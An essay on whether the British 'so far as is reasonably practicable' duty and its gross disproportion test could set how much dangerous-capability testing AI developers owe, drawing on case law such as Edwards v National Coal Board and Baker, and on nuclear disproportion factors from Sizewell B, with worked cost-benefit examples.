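# The British ALARP duty and its gross disproportion test as a rule for how much dangerous-capability testing of AI is enough

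## What the British duty requires and what capability testing leaves open

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack. If the tests find none, the company has to decide whether to stop or to spend more money, time and expert attention on looking harder. British health and safety law has a general rule for roughly this kind of decision. An employer whose work creates a risk must keep reducing it until the burden of the next precaution would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Engineers and regulators call a risk reduced this far ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The rule developed in coal mining and later spread to nuclear reactors and oil platforms. It might also settle how much testing an AI developer owes the public,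 though the fit is imperfect.

### What a negative test result shows

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the usual testing methods. The cheapest is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough. A developer can also test for one skill, such as carrying out laboratory protocols, that experts think novices lack and would need to make a weapon. In the most demanding method, novices work through a harmless simulation of part of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model helped. Automated benchmarks run quickly but often give only a partial view of what a model can do. Studies with human participants take longer and provide better evidence. A developer could nearly always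 have run a more expensive test than the ones it chose.

All these methods depend on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Testers do this by finding better prompts, giving the model tools, allowing repeated attempts or training it further on the task. Under-elicitation happens when testers stop too early and so underestimate the model's ability.

In a hypothetical case, a team wants to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of server. They ask it once, with no means of running code, and it fails. A second team gives the same model a command line and fifty attempts, and it breaks in four times. The first team described its test accurately but wrongly concluded that the model could not break in.

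A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with ability. The Forum's report recommends asking the same question in several wordings, so that the result does not depend on one phrasing, and separating what a model cannot do from what it has been trained to refuse. The two look the same on a crude test. The report also warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to particular uses.

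Even when testers do all this well, they need many failed attempts to gain much reassurance. If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, ten independent attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, and a hundred will all fail about 37% of the time. A tester needs about 300 straight failures to rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence, and that result covers only attempts of the same sort, not those with a different tool or a cleverer prompt.

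A developer who finds no dangerous capability has learned only that a certain amount and kind of effort failed to find one. People who get hold of the model after release may put in more effort than the testers did. A positive result doesn't have this limitation, because the testers have seen the model use the capability.

### The duty in the 1974 Act

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* sets out the general duties. Section 2(1) requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3(1) requires every employer, with the same qualification, to run its business in a way that does not expose people it does not employ to risks to their health or safety.

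Section 3 is the closer parallel for AI, since the victims of a misused model would mostly be strangers to the company that made it. In *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, lists the conditions for section 3 to apply. There must be a dutyholder (the person or organisation with the legal duty) and a risk to someone outside its workforce, and the risk must arise from how the dutyholder conducts its business. It is far from obvious whether a criminal's use of a released model meets that last condition, but a regulator or developer could borrow the standard without settling the question.

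The Act does not define "reasonably practicable". The working meaning comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. Lawyers shorten the statutory phrase, "so far as is reasonably practicable", to SFAIRP, while risk specialists prefer ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats the two as the same test, although SFAIRP qualifies a duty and ALARP describes a level of risk. It adds that formal legal documents must use the words of the statute.

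HSE says the dutyholder must take a precaution unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, meaning that it exceeds the benefit by a wide margin. This is stricter than an ordinary balancing of costs and benefits. HSE illustrates the test with deliberately easy cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Some have criticised the word "grossly". *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025) cites a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court that called the test an unjustified gloss on the statute.

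For harder cases analysts turn both sides into money. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), in which an association of British pipeline operators summarised HSE's view, gives the comparison as a formula. A dutyholder may refuse a measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

The analyst multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor before comparing it with the cost. The factor starts just above 1 and rises with the size of the risk, among other things. Nuclear regulators have done the most to give it numerical values.

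Analysts price the benefit using the value of preventing a fatality, the sum they assign to one statistical death avoided. It reflects how much society wants to spend on small reductions in risk spread over many people, not the price of any named person's life. The British government's guidance *Managing risks to the public* encourages wider use of evidence-based values to make decisions about risk more consistent. The figures need updating, and the pipeline operators updated theirs in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026).

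As an illustration with round numbers, a plant has 20 years left to run, and a new valve would halve the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Over those 20 years, the valve would prevent 0.0005 × 10 × 20 = 0.1 statistical deaths. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would therefore reject the valve if it cost £500,000. A disproportion factor of 3 raises the spending ceiling to £600,000, so the owner must fit the valve.

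The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees safety at nuclear sites, instructs its inspectors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* to ignore whether a dutyholder can afford a measure. They should also refuse to accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole of an argument. ONR prefers to ask what more the dutyholder could do and why it shouldn't do it.

### Good practice, tolerability bands and safety cases

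Most ALARP decisions don't involve a gross disproportion calculation. Regulators look first for relevant good practice, the established precautions they accept as the normal starting point for showing that a risk is ALARP. ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight a court would probably give them. Officially approved codes of practice come first, then regulators' published guidance, then other written standards, and last unwritten industry practice. Good practice only has to be good enough, and may fall well short of the best. A dutyholder may depart from it if they achieve the same protection another way.

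HSE says that a high standard does not become compulsory good practice because a few firms have adopted it; HSE has to evaluate and recognise it first. If one AI company spends months on elicitation, then, its rivals would not have to do the same merely because it did. HSE also says that a new technology may have no relevant good practice. In that case the dutyholder follows whatever partly applies, then asks what more it could do and weighs each further measure from first principles. Capability testing looks much closer to this situation than to that of a mature industry. The Frontier Model Forum describes its own account as a snapshot of fast-changing methods.

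Regulators also sort risks by size. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) set out three tolerability bands: unacceptable, tolerable if ALARP, and broadly acceptable. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for either. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) repeats these boundaries. NIA's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) expected the final version in December 2026.

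In law, the ALARP duty applies in all three bands, as ONR's guide for inspectors explains. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, give the usual description, that risks in the middle band are tolerable only if they are ALARP, which is easy to misread as limiting the duty to that band. A dutyholder can do everything reasonably practicable and still be left with an unacceptable risk, or have a tiny risk and be in breach because it skipped a cheap precaution. The bands mainly govern where the regulator directs its attention.

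Under ONR's draft, inspectors leave risks in the lowest band alone only if the estimate of the risk is credible. Under the same condition, an AI developer could not avoid further testing by citing a low estimate that resulted from limited testing.

The dutyholder usually sets out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators must produce one as a condition of their licence. ONR expects the safety case to identify uncertainties and compensate for them with cautious assumptions. In a safety case for an AI model, a negative capability test would be evidence, perhaps the main evidence, that the model does not need heavy safeguards. ONR also cautions that writing a safety case does not make an installation safe, because somebody has to carry out what it requires, and the same applies to an AI model.

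### Where the two problems match, and where they part

In both settings somebody has to decide when further effort may stop, and stopping too early does far more harm than continuing too long. A missing valve may kill people, while an unnecessary one wastes money. An unnecessary month of testing wastes salaries and computing time and delays the release, but a missed capability could kill people, and a developer cannot recall a model it has published for anyone to download. The gross disproportion test is attractive for AI because it is designed to favour doing too much over doing too little. ONR also asks for a more rigorous demonstration of safety where a hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, and this approach carries over to AI as well.

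The duty was built for measures that reduce risk, and testing does not do so by itself. A guard on a machine lowers the chance of injury as soon as someone fits it, but a capability test only yields information, and the risk falls only if someone acts on that information by adding safeguards, tightening security or holding the model back. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes assessments as informing later decisions about safeguards and further development.

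This changes what goes on the benefit side of the scale. For a valve, the benefit is the reduction in expected harm. For a test, it is a chain:

benefit = chance that the model has the capability × chance that the test finds it × chance that the developer then acts × harm that the action prevents.

In an invented example, a developer thinks after a first round of testing that there is a 2% chance it has missed a dangerous capability. If it has, a further round would have a 50% chance of finding it. The developer would certainly respond to that finding, preventing £400 million of expected harm. The expected benefit of the extra round is therefore 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 × £400 million = £4 million. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer should be ready to spend up to £12 million on it.

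If the developer intends to release the model whatever the test finds, the third term is zero, and so is the benefit, however large the disproportion factor. A naive reading of the rule would therefore excuse a company from testing because it had already decided to ignore the results. Any version of the rule for AI would need to tie the testing to a commitment to act on them.

The first term raises a different problem. The chance that a new model has a hidden ability is what the test is supposed to reveal, whereas an engineer can often estimate the chance of a valve failing from records of other valves. A developer who guesses 0.2% instead of 2% cuts its own testing bill by a factor of ten.

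British law does require some investigation of risks. HSE accepts that new knowledge changes what is ALARP, so sound evidence that a hazard is worse than people thought calls for stronger controls. Employers must also carry out risk assessments, which ONR expects to be "suitable and sufficient" and in proportion to the risk. Section 6 of the 1974 Act, which covers those who make or supply articles and substances for use at work, is the most interesting provision for AI. Under section 6(1)(b), they must arrange whatever testing is necessary to meet their duty to make an article safe. Section 6(2) also requires designers and manufacturers to carry out "any necessary research" to discover risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimise them. Section 6(5) places the same research duty on makers of substances.

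On a natural reading, the position of "so far as is reasonably practicable" means that it limits the duty to eliminate or minimise risks, while only the word "necessary" limits the duty to look for them. It is therefore not obvious that Parliament set the same stopping point for finding risks as for reducing them. Under section 6(6), a manufacturer need not repeat tests that someone else has carried out, where it is reasonable to rely on the results.

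Parliament wrote section 6 with things like machinery and chemicals in mind, and a language model fits its categories badly. The section also does not specify how much research is "necessary", which is what an AI developer whose tests have found no dangerous capabilities would most like to know.

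## Edwards v National Coal Board: how the courts made the test

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when a large part of the side wall fell and killed him. The wall was hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to hold it back. It contained what miners call a glassy slant, a smooth surface that does not bind to the rock around it. This one was a fossilised tree. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the public body that ran Britain's coal mines, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in 1949.

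Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. The duty was absolute, but the Act gave the owner one defence against a claim for damages. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a legal advice organisation, the owner had to prove that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach. Once the wall had fallen, the Board therefore had to prove this defence, and Mrs Edwards didn't have to show that anyone had been careless.

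The Board argued that shoring up every roadway in every mine would be too expensive, according to a post on a safety-law blog, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2010). The answer was that it only had to shore up the roads that needed it. (The post is a loose account, and describes a supporting structure giving way where CASCAIDr describes a hidden defect in the roadway's side.) More than half of the existing roads already had artificial support, so the Board knew how to provide it. But its officials had never considered whether it was reasonably practicable to support this one, and the Board lost.

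The judges in *Edwards* had no evidence that would let them weigh the price of some timber against a man's life. Elliott and Appleby, two lawyers who dislike the test that came out of the case, point out that Lord Justice Asquith himself acknowledged the lack of evidence about the size of the risk and of the sacrifice. They conclude that the court did not use the gross disproportion test to decide the case. That seems right, and it means the Board lost because it had the burden of proof and hadn't done the comparison.

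### Asquith's scales

Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". He said the owner must, before the accident, weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability if it shows a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

Suppose a mine has 500 unsupported roads, and a falling wall kills someone about once in 20 years. The chance of a death on any one road is then about 1 in 10,000 a year. Props would remove the risk. At £2 million for each death prevented, propping one road is worth £200 a year. If the props cost £500 a year, an ordinary cost-benefit test would not require them. Asquith's test probably would, because a risk worth £200 is not insignificant beside a cost of £500. If the props cost £50,000 a year, neither test would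 require them.

Asquith gave no ratio at which a disproportion becomes gross. Regulators introduced the numerical factors decades later. In the same case, Lord Justice Tucker described a sliding scale on which cost counts for less as the risk grows, which is closer to how regulators now choose their factors.

Setting the calculation at a time before the accident protects the owner from hindsight, because once a wall has killed someone, a 1 in 10,000 chance looks like something the owner should have seen coming. It also makes it harder for an owner that never thought about the risk to produce a convenient estimate for the trial.

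### A hidden fault in another mine

Five years later a similar accident produced the opposite result in the House of Lords' *Marshall v Gotham Co* (1954), which Lord Mance later summarised in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). The mine checked its roofs by tapping them and did not prop them. A roof fell because of slickenside, an unusual geological condition, and killed a miner. There was no known way of detecting slickenside before a fall, so the claimant argued that the owner should have propped every roof. Propping every roof was practicable, and the claimant read "reasonably practicable" as meaning only "practicable".

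The Law Lords disagreed. Lord Reid held that an owner must take a practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in the whole circumstances. He thought propping would have been unreasonable here because the danger was very rare and the trouble and expense would have been considerable, though not prohibitive. Props would also have given nothing like complete protection, and might have made the miners feel safer than they were. Asquith's formula, read literally, weighs the whole risk against the measures that would avert it. Reid considered how much of the risk propping would remove, which is also the approach in modern cost-benefit analysis.

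Lord Keith went further and doubted that a court could decide an employer's liability only by weighing the risk against the sacrifice. Lord Oaksey kept Asquith's timing, asking what seemed necessary and sufficient on the best assessment available immediately before the accident. According to Elliott and Appleby, none of the judges used the words "gross disproportion", and Oaksey asked simply whether the precautions were "disproportionate" to the risk.

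In both mines, an undetected fault killed a man where there were no props. The judges in *Marshall* could say how rare the danger was, roughly what propping would involve and how little it would achieve, but in *Edwards* the Board gave the judges too little evidence to do the same.

### The accused has to prove it

These cases were claims for compensation. The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* explains that the general duties in the 1974 Act create no right to sue. But the older civil cases still influence how lawyers understand "reasonably practicable", a phrase that now helps decide whether an employer has committed a crime.

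The burden of proof stayed with the employer. In *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons* (1968), the House of Lords had already placed it there for civil claims under the Factories Act 1961. Section 40 of the 1974 Act does the same for prosecutions, requiring the accused to show that no further precaution was reasonably practicable.

Mr Davies, who ran a plant hire firm, was prosecuted after a reversing digger crushed one of his subcontractors to death. The trial judge told the jury that Davies had to prove his defence on the balance of probabilities, which is an unusual thing to ask of a defendant in a criminal trial, and Davies challenged the rule. The Court of Appeal upheld it in *R v Davies* (2002), while accepting that a jury might therefore convict someone despite having a reasonable doubt. It reasoned that people who choose to run a business in a regulated field accept the controls that come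 with it, and that they know better than anyone what they did and why. If prosecutors had the burden, the court thought, trials would focus on what the authorities said the defendant should have done, and in the most complicated cases the defendant might be the only party with the relevant expertise.

A nursing home company tried again in the Court of Appeal in *R v AH Ltd* (2021), after scalding bath water killed a resident. Its barrister argued that investigators now have ample powers, that both sides in these trials routinely call experts on what was reasonably practicable, and that individuals now risk up to two years in prison. These are decent arguments, and the court did little to rebut them. It held that it had to follow *Davies* because the House of Lords had already approved it.

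The reasoning about expertise would apply unusually well to an AI developer. Outsiders can test a released model, but they usually can't find out which tests the developer considered and dropped, or what its staff expected those tests to find.

### Which risks count

HTM, a traffic management company, had lighting towers 9.1 metres tall at roadworks on the A66 in northern England. Power cables crossed the site at 7.5 metres. Two employees moved a tower without lowering it and died. HTM wanted to tell the jury that it had trained them to lower the towers and could not have foreseen what they did. HSE argued that foreseeability was irrelevant. Thomas (2006) reported in *HSE loses appeal in unforseeable risks case* that HSE also argued that employers should take reasonable steps even against unforeseeable risks.

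The Court of Appeal sided with HTM. LCCSA's *R v HTM Ltd* (2006), a solicitors' association's note on the ruling, records that a defendant may bring evidence that it had taken all reasonable steps to eliminate the likelihood of the accident. The law firm CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* ties this to *Edwards*, because weighing the risk means asking how likely the accident was. The court ruled only on what evidence HTM could put to a jury, and the jury might still have convicted. Thomas's report therefore overstated the ruling when it told employers that they could not be found negligent if employees acted outside their remit.

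The European Commission challenged the British rule in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05). A 1989 EU directive required employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect related to the work, and allowed only narrow exceptions for events such as unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control. The Commission argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" gave British employers a wider exception, because they could cite cost as a defence. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in June 2007. It held that the directive did not make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short of the directive's requirements. The court did not endorse any particular margin between cost and risk.

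*R v Chargot* (2008) began with the death of Shaun Riley, a worker whose dumper truck tipped over in January 2003. His employer complained that the prosecution had never identified what the company should have done differently. *Lords' ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008), a news report in the trade magazine SHP, reports that the prosecution does not have to identify and prove specific acts or omissions, and that the defendant must show it managed the risk so far as was reasonably practicable.

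Lord Hope held that the Act covers only material risks that any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, not "trivial or fanciful" ones. Fifteen years ago, the risk that a chatbot might help someone attack a power grid would have been fanciful. A company that already tests its models for that ability would struggle to call the risk fanciful today, though it could still dispute how likely it is.

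### How hard an employer has to look

Mrs Baker started work at a knitting factory in Sutton in Ashfield in 1971, when she was 15. For 18 years the noise there was about 85 decibels, and she ended up with slight hearing loss. An official code of practice from 1972 set the limit at 90 decibels but warned that this would not protect everyone. In 1976 a new British Standard gave a method for working out how many people lower levels would harm, but the evidence was that nobody in industry used it.

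Lady Justice Smith, in the Court of Appeal, thought that an average employer could and should have compared the risk with the cost of ear protectors by early 1977, and could not reasonably have refused to provide them after that. The UK Supreme Court reversed her decision in 2011 by three votes to two.

Lord Mance, in the majority, objected that she was requiring employers to take expert advice and put a number on a risk when the standards of the time called for neither. Lord Kerr, dissenting, thought an employer's fundamental duty was to use whatever reasonable means it had to find out what dangers its work created. He was scathing about an expert witness who had advised companies on how to comply with the code. Kerr thought the companies should have been asking how to avoid foreseeable harm to their workers.

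For capability testing, this disagreement may matter more than the famous one about gross disproportion. On Mance's view, a developer can stop looking roughly where responsible developers generally stop, while Kerr would require it to keep using any reasonable means of learning more. Mance's approach also works less well in a field with a handful of leading companies, because the possible defendants then set the general practice themselves.

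The majority did limit how far an employer can rely on common industry practice. Lord Dyson noted that complying with a code may be no defence if heavy lobbying has weakened it or if it has fallen behind the science. An employer that knows more than its competitors also has to do more, so the court restored the trial judge's finding that two larger employers were in breach of duty from the start of 1985, years before the average firm. Those companies had understood by early 1983 that noise below 90 decibels could harm some workers, and they hadn't acted quickly enough.

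### The "unjustified gloss"

Smith had written that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before cost can outweigh the case for a precaution. In the best-known sentence in *Baker*, Mance called this "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", since the statute only required the employer to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. The majority did not need to decide the point.

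Mance had already concluded that Mrs Baker's workplace was safe by the standards of its time. The employer therefore needed no excuse, and Mance himself wrote that the question of reasonable practicability did not strictly arise. His remark on that question is *obiter*, which means it may persuade later courts but does not bind them. The other judges did not collectively endorse it either.

| Judge | Whom he favoured | On disproportion |
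|---|---|---|
| Lord Mance | Mainly the employers | Called Smith's test an unjustified gloss |
| Lord Dyson | Mainly the employers | Adopted Mance's two preceding paragraphs, but not this one |
| Lord Saville | Mainly the employers | Agreed with Mance and Dyson in a single paragraph, without mentioning the test |
| Lord Kerr | Mrs Baker | Required a gross disproportion and quoted Asquith |
| Lord Clarke | Mrs Baker | Relied on Kerr's paragraphs about the defence |

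So one judge clearly rejected the test, and two judges in the minority clearly applied it. Someone could argue that Saville's general agreement covers the remark, but it would still be a comment on a point that did not decide the case.

Some lawyers give it more weight than that. Nail, of the law firm Burges Salmon, introduces the sentence with "The Court said", although it contains the phrase "in my view". Elliott and Appleby mention that the dissenting judges referred to gross disproportion, but rely on Mance and *Marshall* to argue that the test has no basis "in law or logic". They think the threshold for a crime should be lower than the one for compensation. Under their suggested figures, an employer would have to pay up to £1.5 million per death prevented to avoid civil liability, but only about £0.5 million to avoid conviction.

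Section 40 undermines their argument that a conviction should require a clearer failure because the prosecution must prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt. On this issue, the section makes the accused prove its case on the balance of probabilities, as they acknowledge earlier in the same article. Their history of *Edwards* is also doubtful. They say the judges read "reasonably practicable" into an unconditional duty and set a high threshold out of respect for Parliament, whereas CASCAIDr traces the qualification to section 102(8) of the 1911 Act.

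HSE and ONR, the nuclear regulator, have continued to use gross disproportion. The Court of Appeal could have settled the matter later in 2011, in the criminal appeals of Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia. It treated *Baker* as relevant to the 1974 Act, mainly on foreseeability, but did not address the test beyond listing factors such as the likelihood and gravity of injury. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, found that English judges, too, often leave a margin in favour of safety when they balance costs and benefits, requiring a precaution unless its costs are disproportionately, and not just marginally, greater than its benefits.

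On balance, gross disproportion is still the working test, but its legal footing is weaker than the official guidance suggests. The decision in *Edwards* did not depend on it, and the court decided *Marshall* without it. There would be little reason for the current proposal to replace the test by legislation if Mance's remark had already abolished it. Mance gave no formula to put in its place, so it is unclear whether he would have let the owner of the invented mine refuse to spend £500 a year to remove a risk worth £200, or would have thought that a reasonable owner would pay. His criticism of the test leaves the burden of proof on the employer.

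### A developer with no calculation to show

Suppose the 1974 duty, or a copy of it, applied to an AI developer. The developer gives its new model a hundred attempts at breaking into a server, without any software tools. Every attempt fails, and the developer releases the model. Six months later, criminals connect the model to ordinary hacking tools and shut down several hospitals. The developer's files contain the test results and the decision to release, but no explanation of why it did no further testing.

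Following *Chargot*, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company's conduct of its business exposed outsiders to a material risk, but would not have to name the test the company should have run. The company would then have to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. If it argued that testing could go on forever, it would be repeating the Coal Board's argument. The court would ask about the next test, which here means giving the model some tools and trying again, perhaps a week's work. If the company had done this with its earlier models, that would count against it, as the roads that already had props counted against the Coal Board.

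The missing record would not itself breach the general duty. Courts judge objectively whether a defendant should have done more, so the company could still call its engineers to testify that, on what they knew at the time of release, the extra week would have been grossly disproportionate. But they would be making that comparison for the first time after the fact, and the other side could challenge every estimate. Separate British regulations require employers with five or more employees to record the significant findings of their risk assessments. An adequate record for the hacking test might take only a page. It would list the further tests the company had considered, with the cost of each and the delay it would cause, then estimate the chance that each would find something and the harm that could follow from missing it.

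A developer could not use its small size as a defence. In *R v Howe and Son (Engineers)* (1999), which Elliott and Appleby discuss, the Court of Appeal held that a company's size and financial strength cannot affect the degree of care it owes. *Marshall* would be a better defence if no known method could have revealed the ability, and if restricting every model as a precaution would have cost a great deal and prevented little. That would be hard to argue if a method as familiar as giving the model tools would have revealed the ability.

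The company might do better with *Baker*, by showing that it had followed a respectable published standard and that responsible developers did no more. Mustill's judgment in an earlier deafness case, which the UK Supreme Court quoted, supports this defence. He thought that even when an employer had lacked the initiative to seek out facts that were not obvious, a court "must be slow to blame him for not ploughing a lone furrow". The defence would be much weaker if one of the company's researchers had written, before release, that testing without tools was likely to miss what the model could do.

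## Sizewell B: how nuclear regulators put numbers on disproportion

British regulators still take their starting figures for gross disproportion from a 1980s public inquiry into a nuclear power station. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned body that generated power for England and Wales, wanted to build a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell on the Suffolk coast. The inquiry, run by the barrister Sir Frank Layfield, examined whether the project should go ahead, including how safe the reactor would be and how much more the Board should spend on making it safer. Layfield's report was published in 1987.

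ONR traces the figures to John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, which was then the nuclear licensing authority. Locke suggested these disproportion factors to the inquiry:

| People at risk | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|
| Workers | Up to 3 |
| Members of the public, low risk | About 2 |
| Members of the public, high risk | About 10 |

The dutyholder may refuse a measure only if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds the disproportion factor. Suppose a measure would prevent £1 million of expected harm to people living near a plant. If those people face a high risk, the factor is 10, so the dutyholder may refuse only if the measure costs more than £10 million. If they face a low risk, the factor is 2 and the threshold falls to £2 million.

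That is a wide range to settle with only the words "high" and "low". In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE calls the figures rules of thumb and doesn't derive them or define where a low risk becomes a high one. It also says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and that it has no algorithm for deciding. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) repeats both statements and still takes 10 as the starting point for high risks. Outside the nuclear industry, offshore safety cases use their own factors, and slides from UKOPA (2006), the pipeline operators' association, put the factor at "rarely" more than about 30.

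### From three numbers to a sliding scale

Layfield himself recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk people should have to tolerate, and thought that public opinion should underlie them. Many experts believed that the public could not follow such numbers, or did not want to. Layfield also noticed that the Board's design criteria differed from the principles nuclear inspectors used to assess designs, and asked both sides to remove the avoidable inconsistencies. HSE recalled this when it revised those principles in 1992.

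In December 1987 the energy minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that HSE planned to publish a discussion document in the new year, according to Hansard (1987). It appeared two months later as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). HSE revised it in 1992, after a second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes, had examined a proposed station at Hinkley Point.

The revised document replaced Locke's jump from 2 to 10 with a gradual increase. The higher the risk, the more an employer must spend, in proportion, to reduce it. Just below the level HSE considers unacceptable, the employer must keep spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate, even if the reduction is marginal. Near the bottom of the tolerable band, it may not be worth spending anything. An appendix on cost-benefit analysis makes the factor depend on the level of risk before the measure is taken, but doesn't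 give values for the factor. HSE wrote that neither the regulator nor the industry had asked for precise values, because both saw the drawbacks of regulating by "(arbitrary) numbers".

HSE based the limits of the tolerable band largely on risks people already accepted. The limit for workers, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year, was about the highest that any substantial group of them ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. The limit for the public was 1 in 10,000, which happened to be roughly the average chance of dying in a traffic accident. Barnes had proposed 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general.

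HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to all the hazards HSE regulates. It calls for a "transparent bias on the side of health and safety" when comparing costs with risks, but puts no figure on the bias. It does give a value for preventing a fatality, about £1 million in 2001 prices. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to lower their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 people would together pay about £1 million to prevent one expected death. HSE doubled the figure for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them.

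### Basic Safety Levels and Objectives

Nuclear inspectors use a more detailed version of the same slope. ONR has nine numerical targets, each for a different measure of risk, such as the dose to a worker in a year or the chance of an accident that harms the public. Each target has a Basic Safety Level, above which the risk is unacceptable, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which it is broadly acceptable. ONR expects a new facility to at least meet the Level and to aim for the Objective where that is reasonably practicable.

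For employees who work with radiation, ONR sets the Level at 20 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a year, which is also the legal limit, and the Objective at 1 millisievert a year. For other employees on the site, the Level is 2 millisieverts and the Objective is 0.1.

ONR's guidance on ALARP describes Locke's factors and these targets separately, but a common reading connects them, with a factor of 10 at the Level falling to 1 at the Objective. This reading fits the 1992 slope well enough for the public, but less well for workers, because Locke suggested a factor of no more than 3 for them. It is also doubtful that the factor should reach 1 at the Objective. By the conversion HSE used in 1992, a yearly dose of 1 millisievert carries a risk of death of about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is 50 times the 1 in a million that HSE treats as broadly acceptable.

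Suppose an analyst still uses this scale for members of the public, with a factor of 1 at a yearly risk of 1 in a million and 10 at 1 in 10,000. Between those points, the analyst makes the factor rise with the square root of the risk. The table shows the most a dutyholder would have to spend each year to remove the whole risk to one person, with each death prevented valued at £2 million.

| Yearly risk of death | Expected harm | Factor | Spending ceiling |
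|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £2 | 1 | £2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | £20 | 3.2 | £63 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £200 | 10 | £2,000 |

The risk rises 100-fold from top to bottom, and the ceiling rises 1,000-fold. With a constant factor, the ceiling would also rise 100-fold. It rises faster here because the factor puts more weight on each pound of harm as the risk increases, so the penalty for leaving people under-protected grows faster than the risk. On this scale, the ceiling is proportional to the risk raised to the power of 1.5.

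The square root is only the analyst's choice. If the factor rose in a straight line with risk, it would be 1.8 at a risk of 1 in 100,000, and the middle ceiling would be £36 rather than £63.

Because the factor rises with the risk before a measure is taken, an owner could lower the spending ceiling by splitting a large project into small improvements. Suppose one project would cut a person's yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The factor is 10, and the ceiling is £1,980 a year. If the owner makes the same cut through many small improvements, the factor falls a little after each one, and the ceilings add up to only about £1,330 a year. ONR's guidance limits this practice by expecting dutyholders to start with the safest option and to consider combinations of measures.

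The targets may soon change. In March 2026 the government accepted all 47 recommendations of a 2025 review of nuclear regulation (Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation*, 2026). The dispute over radiation targets is part of that reform. But in September, Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that some promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

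### Working the formula through

A hypothetical chemical plant has 20 years left to run. Each year, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 30 people nearby, cost £20 million in evacuation and clean-up, and do £50 million of damage to the plant. A new control system costing £450,000 would remove the risk.

Over 20 years, the chance of an explosion is about 1 in 500. If each death prevented is valued at £1 million, the system's expected benefit is £100,000, made up of £60,000 for deaths prevented and £40,000 for evacuation and clean-up costs avoided. The system also saves the owner £100,000 in expected damage to the plant. The owner deducts this saving from the system's price, which leaves a net cost of £350,000, or 3.5 times the benefit.

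| Factor | Most the owner must spend, net of savings | Must the owner install the system? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100,000 | No |
| 3 | £300,000 | No |
| 10 | £1,000,000 | Yes |

The system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which uses a factor of 1, by a wide margin. It would also fail narrowly under Locke's highest factor for workers, but it would be required under his factor for high risks to the public.

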